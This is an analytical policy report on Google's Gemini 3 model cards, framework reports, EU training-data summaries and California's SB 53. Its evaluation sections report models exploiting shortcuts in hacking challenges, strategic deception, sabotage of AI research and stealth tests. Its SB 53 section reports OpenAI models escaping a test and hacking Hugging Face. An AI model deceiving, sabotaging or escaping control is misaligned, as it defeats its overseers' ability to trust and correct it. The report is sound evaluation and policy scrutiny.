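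The summary is vague about data sources. The template calls for a list of large public datasets, but Google names none and instead refers to "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". It gives much the same answer where it should list the most relevant internet domains it crawled. A publisher therefore cannot tell from the summary whether Google used its website. Much of the general description also repeats the November model card almost word for word.

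One document covers a family of models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and several image and speech models. Google says all of them build on Gemini 3 Pro. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, objected in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that this makes it difficult to determine which data went into which model.

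The entries on dates and synthetic data illustrate the problem. The template asks for the latest date on which Google collected training data, but Google gives Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cut-off, January 2025. Google also says it generated synthetic training data with the "externally available Gemini 3 family of models", none of which was on the EU market before November 2025. That answer presumably concerns later models in the family, but Google does not say which.

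The lab gave the summary a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness in its *GPAI Training Transparency* rankings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, while two models from Pleias, a small French developer, received an A+ on both measures. Google's summary is therefore about as informative as those of its largest competitors, but Pleias's grades suggest that a company can meet the template's requirements much more fully.

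The lab also lists 46 models from various companies that, on its preliminary analysis, need a summary but for which it found none. Fourteen of them are Google's. At least one of these, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is open to dispute because Google names it as part of the Gemini 3 Pro family. The list also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which the lab apparently does not consider exempt as an older model.

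## Gemini 3 Pro's safety documents in November 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and published the model card and the framework report the same day. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had taken 22 days to publish the first card and about five weeks to publish the first severe-risk results. The framework report is far more detailed than the 2.5 Pro cards, but Google left out several of the numbers behind its conclusions. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3*, found the report "highly frustrating to read" for this reason, though he saw no severe-risk problem in the model.

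### Release day

Google announced that it was releasing Gemini 3 Pro "in preview" in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, a post by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the heads of Google DeepMind. Everyone could use the model in the Gemini app, paying subscribers could use it in Search, and developers could build with it. Unlike the experimental label on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the preview label did not delay the safety documents.

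Google posted the card a few hours early. Someone who saved a copy of Google DeepMind's file noted at 13:16 Central European Time that the company had already withdrawn it. Goldman (2025), in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*, reported that developers were excitedly sharing the leaked card, and Kellogg (2025), in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, copied out its benchmark scores after the address stopped working. The file, titled "External Model Card - November 18, 2025 - v2", already included the table of severe-risk results, so Google had reached its verdicts before the release. Outsiders could not establish whether it had done so for 2.5 Pro.

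The framework report gives only its month of publication, but the technology news site The Stack linked to it and quoted from it on launch day. Both documents therefore appeared on the day of the public release. The model was already at the top of the LMArena leaderboard by then, so some outsiders had probably used it earlier, as with 2.5 Pro.

Google later revised the card. In the current version, Google DeepMind states that the model "now features Deep Think mode" and that safety tests in this mode gave consistent results. The early file has neither statement, and at launch Google was still testing Deep Think and planned to release it in the following weeks. Google DeepMind's index still dates the card to 18 November, so readers cannot tell whether the Deep Think results appeared before subscribers could use the mode. The card has only two sentences about those results, whereas Gemini 2.5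 Deep Think had a 20-page card.

The revision also weakened the wording of the manipulation finding. In the early file, the results "did not near alert thresholds". In the current card, the model "does not reach" them, which would be true even if it came close. The detailed results in the framework report still have the stronger wording.

### CBRN tests

For CBRN risks, Google DeepMind assessed whether the model would help attackers with low to medium resources more than the internet already does. It used multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and expert red teaming, and considered evidence from outside testers.

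The multiple-choice questions are useful mainly for ruling out danger by showing that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need. A model that passes may still be of little practical help. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, especially on those about DNA cloning, but not on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

The model's answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate, but they added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail an attacker would need. In the red teaming, experts split each attack scenario into stages, each with a summary of what someone could learn from the internet alone, and tried to get more than that from the model. Google found "minimal uplift" in all four CBRN domains, mostly from saved time. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable, but not very new.

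This red teaming covered chemistry, which Google's own experts had not examined in open-ended questions for 2.5 Pro. Otherwise, the account is less detailed than the one for Deep Think in August. It omits the number of experts and any estimates of an attacker's chance of success.

Outside testers found that the model could save time for people with technical training, but was of minimal use to people with less training and sometimes made them worse off. Testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Google considered these findings consistent with its own.

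The laboratory trial could have been the most informative evidence, because written tests cannot measure hands-on skill. Panoplia Laboratories randomly assigned novices to work on a biological threat scenario with either language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded the trial. Google lists the preliminary results among the evidence that did not point to severe harm, but gives no figures. Zvi asked what readers were supposed to learn from a trial of an older model without being given the results.

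### The Deep Think reversal and the new definitions

In the same report, Google withdrew its August warning that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached the CBRN CCL. Google DeepMind wrote that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It did not explain what it had analysed, when it had finished the analysis or whether outside experts had taken part. The Deep Think card, dated 1 August, still lists the question as open.

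Google also did not specify which definition of the CCL it had used. It had replaced the CBRN definition in September, between the warning and the reversal. The report mentions the "updated" framework only afterwards, and this order suggests that Google applied the old definition. The reversal may well be correct. Google had noted in August that a real attack requires restricted materials and specialised skills, and further study may have shown that the model did not help enough with these obstacles. But outsiders can't tell how much of the change, if any, came from a new standard rather than new evidence.

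The September definitions affect every comparison with earlier 2025 results. To apply the new CBRN definition, Google must estimate how likely and how large the additional harm would be. It calls such estimates "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data.

Flynn and colleagues explained that Google had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. There is a good case for this, because a model can know a great deal about weapons without making an attack more likely. The new CBRN definition is also broader in one respect, since it covers attackers with medium resources as well as those with few. But version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework does not define "severe" numerically. It also replaces the cyber CCL's numerical threshold, a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack, with "sufficient uplift".

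### Cyber attacks

Google began with more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years. Experts estimated what each phase of an attack had cost and how much of it AI could automate. Google and an outside company used this work to develop 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. Each challenge tests a single difficult step, such as writing code to exploit a known weakness.

Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge and could run commands, write programs and search the web. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models.

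Some of that increase may come from the set-up, because Gemini 3 Pro had extra tools and could take more steps. Google DeepMind acknowledged that this ruled out a strict comparison. The earlier score also changed. In its 2025 cards, Google reported that both the March version of 2.5 Pro and Deep Think solved 4 hard challenges, not 6. Google does not explain the difference, which could come from a later version of 2.5 Pro or more attempts.

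In two of the 11 solved challenges, the model found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the records, judged that the model could probably have succeeded without the shortcuts, and counted both as solved. Zvi objected that exploiting a shortcut in a hacking test makes a model more worrying, and that Google seemed to miss this. Counting both as solved was a cautious way to measure ability, but it doesn't address the model's use of shortcuts.

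Because the model had solved nearly all the older challenges, the verdict depended on its failure to finish any of the 13 simulated attacks. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that completes most stages of an attack gets the same zero as one that fails at the start. The CCL concerns help for human attackers, who could carry out the missing stages themselves. Google wrote in the report that even partial automation of these skills could make sophisticated attacks cheaper. It did not publish how far the model got or how many attempts the model had, but said it hoped to give more details later.

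Outside testers found the model faster than people at some well-defined tasks but weaker on hard ones. Zvi still believes that Gemini 3 probably gives attackers substantial help and that Google is playing this down. He bases this partly on Anthropic's reports of recent cyber attacks, not on tests of Gemini. The published scores clearly support Google's finding that the model met the alert threshold, but they are much weaker evidence that it stayed below the CCL.

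### Harmful manipulation

Google had added manipulation to its framework two months earlier. Zvi praised the company for covering a risk that other major developers do not treat as a top-level threat, but criticised almost everything about how it reported the tests.

Google's study had 610 participants, all in the UK, of whom 421 talked to a chatbot and 189 read flashcards. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was no more effective than 2.5 Pro because it found no statistically significant difference between them. As Zvi pointed out, a study can also fail to detect a real difference because it is too small.

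Google reported the effects as odds ratios, including values of 3.44 and 3.57, but not the share of people who changed their minds. An odds ratio of 3.5 could mean an increase from 5% to about 16% or from 50% to about 78%, which would be very different findings about how persuasive the model is. Zvi also noted that the study cannot show how much the manipulative techniques added to ordinary persuasion, because the chatbot had instructions for both.

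A separate test measured how often the model tries to manipulate, whether or not it succeeds. A chatbot played a user who had to make a decision, and Gemini advised it. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide. Google DeepMind gave no rates, and the model card omits the finding.

Zvi assumed that the missing numbers must be bad, but their absence does not show that. Google said it relied mainly on the study with people because the CCL concerns effective misuse, and it saw no evidence that more frequent cues made the model more effective. This is a fair reading of the CCL. But ordinary users have good reason to care about a model that manipulates them without being told to, and Google could have published the rates without helping anyone misuse the model.

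Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. They found a low rate of openly harmful answers, but Google again did not publish the rate. However, Kowal, Timm and colleagues found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade someone, without any trick to get around its safeguards. The topics included radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics.

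The two results may be compatible, since the prompts and scoring probably differed, and willingness to persuade is not the same as success. But Google did not name the testers or publish their numbers, so outsiders cannot work out why the findings differ.

### AI research and misalignment

To test whether the model could automate AI research, Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, leaving out the two that require internet access. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and Google generally counted the best one. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three.

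Zvi read the chart as showing that the model beat the human reference on two tasks, and stressed that it had two hours per attempt while a person had eight. However, the model's sixteen attempts add up to 32 hours, so the comparison overstates its performance. Zvi accepted Google's conclusion that the model was not close to a dangerous level in this area.

Google describes the combined score as "substantially below" the alert threshold but gives neither number in its written results. It had reported an average of 0.96 for Deep Think, just below the human score of 1. If Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well, the threshold must be well above human performance on these tasks. That could be reasonable, because a model reaches the CCL only if it can automate the work of an entire research team, but readers need the number to judge the safety margin.

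A second CCL concerns whether people have already used a model to speed up AI progress substantially. Google used the same benchmark to rule this out. Google DeepMind's framework also allows the company to use evidence about the pace of its own research, which would be more direct, but the report contains none.

The misalignment tests were exploratory. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness and 1 of 4 on stealth, the same totals Google had reported for Deep Think.

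Outside testers found that the model was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage. They also found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind accepted that the deception could affect users in rare cases, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth. Neither finding appears in the model card.

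Google also found records in which the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment. It checked for deliberate underperformance and found none.

### The completeness checklist

| Item | Model card | Framework report |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Not specified for severe risks | Given by domain; some tests used an earlier version |
| Methods | Names of some tests | Described for each domain, with gaps for the new cyber challenges |
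| Results | A sentence or two per domain | Detailed, but several important figures missing |
| Thresholds | CCLs listed; cyber alert threshold met | CCLs defined; alert thresholds not given as numbers |
| Safeguards | Listed | Described, without measured strength |
| Named outside testers | None | Only Panoplia, for a trial of 2.5 Pro |
| Reasons for release | No CCL reached | No CCL reached; internal approval |

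The framework report covers more of the list than any of the cards for 2.5 Pro, particularly on methods. It is weakest on the version tested, the outside testers and the safeguards.

Outside testers worked only with an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google also ran its full CBRN and misalignment tests on an earlier version. A practical reason is that outside tests take time and Google may keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. Google DeepMind compared the versions with general capability tests and ran a limited set of extra CBRN tests on the final one. These checks are less reassuring about deception, because further training can change how a model tends to behave without making it more capable. Google does not report that anyone repeated the deception tests on the final version.

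Pichai's launch post partly makes up for the missing names by mentioning early access for the UK AI Security Institute and independent assessments by Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google named the assessors and gave the institute access earlier, relative to launch, than it had for 2.5 Pro.

But the post does not say which of these organisations ran which tests. It refers readers to the model card, which does not name them. Readers of the framework report therefore cannot tell who found the strategic deception, or ask them whether Google summarised their work fairly. The AI Agent Index, which documents AI agents and their safety practices, noted a similar gap for the Gemini app in the 2.5 period, when outside testers were "mentioned, but not named". Some testers may want confidentiality, but that can hardly apply to these four organisations, because Google had named them in its own announcement.

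Google describes filters on what goes into the model, training to refuse dangerous requests, and rules for what the model may answer. For example, the model may explain a publicly known software flaw but not give concrete help with an attack. Internal and external red teams look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around these protections. Google states that the cyber safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed" but does not publish how often the red teams succeeded. In the model card, Google names vulnerability to jailbreaks as one of the model's main risks and claims an improvement over 2.5 Pro.

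Zvi complained that Google had assessed whether the safeguards work but had not published the result. He also quoted Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), who rated Gemini less safe than GPT, Claude and Grok on measures including jailbreaks and help with biological weapons. But CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that the model achieved state-of-the-art scores in the centre's tests of text and vision. The framework does not require a safety case for a model that reaches no CCL, so Google's own rules did not oblige it to show that the safeguards were strong. Their strength still matters if the verdict on cyber risks is as uncertain as the evidence suggests.

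The results for ordinary harmful content are also hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro did 3.1% worse than 2.5 Pro on images and 0.2% worse across languages. Google marked both changes "non-egregious", saying that a manual review had found mostly false alarms or minor violations. Zvi considered this presentation clearly worse than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

Google explained the release in little more than a sentence, saying that the model had reached no CCL and that the company had approved the launch through its "internal decision making processes". In August, Google DeepMind had named its Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that made release decisions, but the Gemini 3 Pro documents do not name it.

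### Traces of EU law

Some of the new material closely resembles what the EU asks for. The Deep Think card is a useful comparison because Google published it on 1 August 2025, the day before the EU duties began to apply.

| Deep Think card, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro documents, November 2025 | EU counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm from "powerful capabilities" | Severe risks from "high-impact capabilities" | The AI Act's term for the abilities that give a model systemic risk |
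| No entry on earlier models it builds on | "Model dependencies" | An entry in the Code of Practice's documentation form |
| General description of training data | Six kinds of data source, including crawled pages and user data | Type and origin of training data |
| No section on distribution | Distribution channels and terms for "downstream providers" | Information for companies that build on the model |

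Google wrote in the card that it had added information on training data, distribution and intended uses to help developers. The Deep Think card already had a section on intended uses, so the main addition to that section is a list of systems into which developers should not build the model. Google also states that using the model requires no particular hardware or software. This is an unusual detail to include for an online service, but it makes sense as an answer to a question on a form.

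The list of data sources is an improvement. The *Google Transparency Report* from CRFM, a Stanford University research centre, gave Google a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. Google had answered that it used "most of these industry methods", then gave much the same general description as in its older cards.

The framework report's clearest use of EU language is the phrase "our systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes", in a passage on outside testing. Elsewhere, Google writes of "severe" risks, so the EU term may come from text that Google had prepared for the AI Office. Google DeepMind's September framework also refers to managing "systemic risk" and to "post-market monitoring", and it divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and acceptance, as the Code does. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, also uses "Post-market monitoring" as a heading in its model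 document, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), whose title includes the Code's name for such frameworks.

Someone at Google probably had the EU rules in mind when writing these passages, but that does not establish that the rules caused Google to publish more, or to publish sooner. Companies outside EU jurisdiction also use terms such as "post-market monitoring", which is common in product safety. Google had faced months of criticism over 2.5 Pro and had already published detailed severe-risk results for Deep Think before the duties applied. The framework report also contains much more detail than the Code requires companies to make public.

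Google published Gemini 3 Pro's summary of training content, which the AI Act requires, months late. This suggests that EU law was not the main reason Google published the model's safety documents on time in November.

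## What California has required at release since January 2026

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required a public account of a model's most serious risks by the day of release. EU rules do not require this. The law covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and it is unclear which Gemini models qualify.

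SB 53 replaced a stricter proposal, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California Assembly calls the new law "much narrower" and its approach "very light-touch". A company has to publish a report but does not need approval to release the model.

### What a transparency report must contain

The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets out two levels of duty. Every frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained or begun to train a model above the computing threshold, must publish seven basic items:

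- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

None of these items concerns danger. A large frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarise:

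- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow its framework for that model

Google's revenue is far above $500 million, so it owes all four summaries for any Gemini model that the law covers.

The law does not define "summary" or require scores, so a verdict and a sentence or two per risk, as in the Gemini 3 Pro card, might be enough. A company must describe how far outside evaluators took part, but it does not have to name them or report what they found. The law's list of required disclosures also omits the version tested and the reasons for release, both of which are on the completeness checklist.

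The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
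- evading the control of its developer or user

Harmful manipulation is not on this list, although Google's framework and the EU Code both cover it. The cyber definition is also narrower than Google's, because it covers attacks a model carries out largely by itself, but not help for human attackers. Google could therefore argue that the law does not require it to publish a finding that a model makes human hackers more effective.

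Google can comply using an existing kind of document, because the law lets companies include the required information in a larger document and gives model cards as an example. This rule applies separately to the basic items and the risk summaries, so a company can probably put them in different documents.

### Which releases count as deployment

A company must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model. If the law had been in force in March 2025 and had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to publish a report with severe-risk results by the day of release.

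To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The law does not distinguish between experimental, preview and stable releases, or between free and paid ones. It also sets no minimum number of users, so giving a single outside company access can count as deployment.

The law exempts access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This clearly covers hired testers and probably covers an early appearance on a leaderboard such as LMArena. Outsiders can therefore use a model before its documentation is legally due.

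The exemption might also help Google if it again described a release as an experiment to gather feedback, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That description would be hard to believe for a public release but more plausible for a release to a few partners, especially if they reported back on the model's performance. The law does not explain how to identify the primary purpose when partners both test a model and use it for their own work.

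A low-risk release that Google exempts from its capability assessment can still count as deployment under California's law, in which case Google would owe a transparency report. But the report only has to summarise assessments that Google made under its own framework, so there might be little to summarise.

### When a new version needs a report

The duty applies to new frontier models and to "substantially modified" versions of existing ones. The law does not define the phrase, so Google can largely set its own test, but large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

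In version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind set two conditions for reassessing a new model version. The model must have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and Google must believe that this could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The company considers factors such as the model's size, origins and general benchmark scores, and may also rerun some of the automated severe-risk tests.

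The second condition is hard to meet. Google's example of a change that would meet it is a version that reaches a CCL when the previous one had not. A version could be much better at hacking than its predecessor and still not meet the condition, as long as Google thought it was safely below the CCL. Google might then not have to publish a new transparency report, even though outsiders would want to know about the improvement.

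Google's approach is defensible because companies update their models often, and fully reassessing a model after each minor change would take time that safety staff could spend on more dangerous models. The EU Code treats updates similarly, but the AI Office receives the company's reasons for accepting the risk and can question them, while the Californian public may see only a summary that omits those reasons.

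Google also treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A higher version number, such as 3.1 instead of 3, does not by itself show whether Google considers a release a new model.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, meaning single calculations such as additions or multiplications.

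A company that trains a model on 25,000 AI chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would get 10^19 operations a second in total. It would reach the threshold in 10 million seconds, or about 116 days.

The law counts later training as well as the original run. If the company stops the original run after 100 days, it has used about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. If it then spends 20 days on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, it adds about 1.7 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.04 × 10^26 and making the model a frontier model.

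The total also carries over to later versions. If the company trains this model for one more week and releases the result, the new version is also above the threshold, even though the extra week used little computing power. Several small updates can together push a model over the threshold even if none would alone.

The law is less clear about how to count a small model trained on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. It includes further training that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model" but does not mention distillation, so a company that builds a new small model this way could argue that the larger model's training does not count. This matters for cheaper models such as Google's Flash series. Google has said that Gemini 3 Flash builds on Gemini 3 Pro, which could mean either further training or distillation.

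The count also depends on how precisely the chips calculate. The law counts every operation equally, but chips can perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov put the usual gain on older chips at a factor of two. The same chips running for the same time could therefore produce a total above or below the threshold, depending on the precision used.

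### Whether Gemini models pass the threshold

Google does not state its models' total training compute in its framework, on its frontier safety page or in its index of model cards. In the framework, Google DeepMind defines frontier models by their capabilities, particularly compared with other Google models. A model can therefore meet Google's definition of a frontier model without meeting California's.

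Outsiders can't work out from the published details of Gemini 3 whether Gemini 3 Pro reaches the threshold either. A rule of thumb estimates the operations in a model's original training as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens it processed. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count. Google's summary of training content puts the text data for the Gemini 3 family at more than 10 trillion tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.7 trillion active parameters to reach the threshold, while one trained on 50 trillion would need about 330 billion. Google has published neither the parameter count nor an exact number of tokens.

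A leading model is not necessarily above the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes training after the original run, which SB 53 also counts.

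Kaplan's statement does not show that Gemini models are also below the threshold. He said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models could be above it, as Nesov pointed out, and Google may train differently. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believed it trained models more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If so, Google may need more operations to produce a model of similar ability, which makes its flagship models more likely to be covered. But he also said that Anthropic did not know other companies' figures, which they usually keep secret for competitive reasons.

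Coverage can also differ between Google's own models. Google becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins to train one model above the threshold, but it must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model above the threshold or a substantially modified version of one. So a flagship Gemini model might need a report when a smaller model released the same week does not.

Companies that the law regulates have already criticized the threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the threshold alone. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called this gap a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover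 the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed the law but has now asked the state to strengthen it. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most companies'.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. It has to consider whether people outside a company can verify that a model is covered, which they currently cannot do for Gemini.

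### Which documents Google uses to comply

Google does not identify its SB 53 transparency reports where readers would expect to find them. Google DeepMind's model card index does not mention the law. Its frontier safety page points to safety reports and model cards but does not connect either to SB 53. The only reference to the law in Google's framework is a footnote link to Anthropic's compliance framework for it.

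*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published separate frameworks for meeting their legal duties, and tentatively welcomes Google's apparent decision not to do so. A single framework is easier to follow than two that might conflict. But Google could keep one framework and still add a line to each model card stating whether the card serves as a transparency report.

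Google's model cards are the most likely candidates for the report SB 53 requires, because the law names model cards as an acceptable format and Google publishes one for each of its main models. The introduction to Google DeepMind's February model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), describes the card's purpose as providing "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance. It does not mention a legal duty, but the card could still satisfy the law, because SB 53 does not require a company to label its report.

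Without a label, outsiders cannot tell whether the law required Google to publish a card. If a card appears late or omits the risk summaries, Google may have broken the law, considered the model too small to be covered, or put the information in another document. A label would also show whether Google has to explain any redactions, since that duty applies only to documents it publishes to comply with the law.

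Regardless of the label, a frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements anywhere about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. Google could still face a penalty if it wrongly played down such a risk in a voluntary framework report.

### How the duty compares with the EU Model Report

| | California's transparency report | EU Model Report |
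|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The public | The AI Office |
| Timing | Before or at deployment | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with a possible delay of 15 business days for most of the evidence |
| Content | Seven basic items and, from large developers, four summaries about catastrophic risk | Detailed test results, samples, safeguards and reasons for release |
| Trigger | Deploying a new or substantially modified model that took more than 10^26 operations to train | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market; the AI Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations |

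The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so a Gemini model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would normally need a Model Report but not a Californian transparency report. The AI Office would receive a detailed account of the model's risks, but SB 53 would not require Google to publish anything about it.

A company must keep its EU Model Report up to date after release, but SB 53 requires a new transparency report only when the company deploys another model or a substantially modified version. If Google discovered months after release that a Gemini model was more dangerous than it had thought, SB 53 would not require it to correct the transparency report, although knowingly leaving a false claim in place might count as misleading.

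## Shorter documents for later Gemini 3 models

After Gemini 3 Pro, Google kept publishing model cards promptly but put less in them. Of nine cards for later language and speech models in the series, only those for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash report a full new set of severe-risk tests. For the other models, Google relied mainly on results from another Gemini model.

| Model | Card date | Severe-risk findings |
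|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | Borrowed from Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | New |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 March 2026 | Borrowed from 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Borrowed from 3.1 Pro, plus a new cyber test |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio | June 2026, expanded 26 August | Borrowed from 3.1 Pro and, in August, also from 3.7 Flash |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July 2026 | Borrowed from 3.1 Pro |
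| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | Borrowed from 3.1 Pro, plus a new cyber test |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | New |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Borrowed from 3.7 Flash |

Most of these dates come from Google DeepMind's index and may be update dates. None of the nine cards gives the model's release date, so the cards alone cannot show that Google published them on time.

There is other evidence of when the cards for three of the models appeared. TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* gives 19 February as the release date of 3.1 Pro, which is also the date of its card. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the model card for safety information, so that card was probably ready at launch. The post also dates the release of 3.7 Flash to three weeks after that of 3.6 Flash. The cards for these two models are 23 days apart, which suggests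 that the 3.6 Flash card was also on time, or nearly so.

### The Deep Think upgrade before Gemini 3.1 Pro

Some people outside Google were using Gemini 3.1 Pro a week before its card appeared. Google upgraded Gemini's Deep Think mode on 12 February (Payne, 2026, *Google’s new Gemini 3 Deep Think update pushes the boundaries of AI*). When it released 3.1 Pro, Google described the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind that upgrade. Subscribers to its Ultra plan could use the new Deep Think in the Gemini app, and selected researchers and companies could use it through the API.

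Google published no safety results with the upgrade. According to Zvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy organisation, asked whether he had missed the safety document. Google later corrected its first answer, saying that the upgrade did not trigger any requirement under the Frontier Safety Framework, but that it had run extra tests and would share them shortly. Zvi welcomed the tests but called the delay unacceptable.

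Google's position is hard to reconcile with the Gemini 3 Pro framework report, in which Google DeepMind promised a further risk assessment for any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, Google DeepMind reported 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 77.1% for 3.1 Pro. The upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6%. Google may have meant only increases relevant to severe risks, but it could hardly have ruled out such increases without testing.

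Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were focusing on the wrong issue. He argued that anyone could already get better answers from an existing model by using more computing power on each question, so companies should test models with large amounts of computing power from the start. This is a good argument about how to test models but a weak defence of this release, because the upgrade used a new model. At the time, people believed that Google had only built a better system around Gemini 3 Pro.

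The gap could also matter under California's SB 53. If the law covers 3.1 Pro and the model counts as new or substantially modified, Google's transparency report was due when outsiders first used the model through Deep Think, not a week later.

### Results in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) has nine pages, one more than the Gemini 3 Pro card. It reports a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode and concludes that the model reached no CCL. It shows progress in several areas since the November results but gives fewer of the underlying numbers.

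| Domain | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | "accurate and occasionally actionable" information | "highly accurate and actionable" information, with gaps at critical stages |
| Cyber attacks | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 simulated attacks | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, no scores |
| Harmful manipulation | Highest odds ratio 3.6 | Highest odds ratio 3.6 |
| AI research | Average of 1.04 on RE-Bench | Average of 1.27 on RE-Bench |
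| Misalignment | 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges, 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Better at situational awareness, similar at stealth, no totals |

In its CBRN assessment, Google no longer describes the model's information as only occasionally useful to an attacker. It now bases its verdict on the model's failure to give new or sufficiently complete instructions for critical stages. Google does not say how many stages it tested or how close the model came to giving such instructions.

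The cyber result is the hardest to assess. Google reports that 3.1 Pro is more capable than Gemini 3 Pro and met the alert threshold again, but gives no score. Google based its November verdict on the 13 simulated attacks, and readers of the February card cannot tell whether 3.1 Pro completed any of them.

Google found that, after accounting for the cost of running the model, 3.1 Pro did considerably worse at cyber tasks with Deep Think than without it. Even with a lot of computing power, Deep Think did not appear to make the model more capable. This supports Google's claim that the upgrade added little cyber risk, but it does not show how dangerous the new underlying model was.

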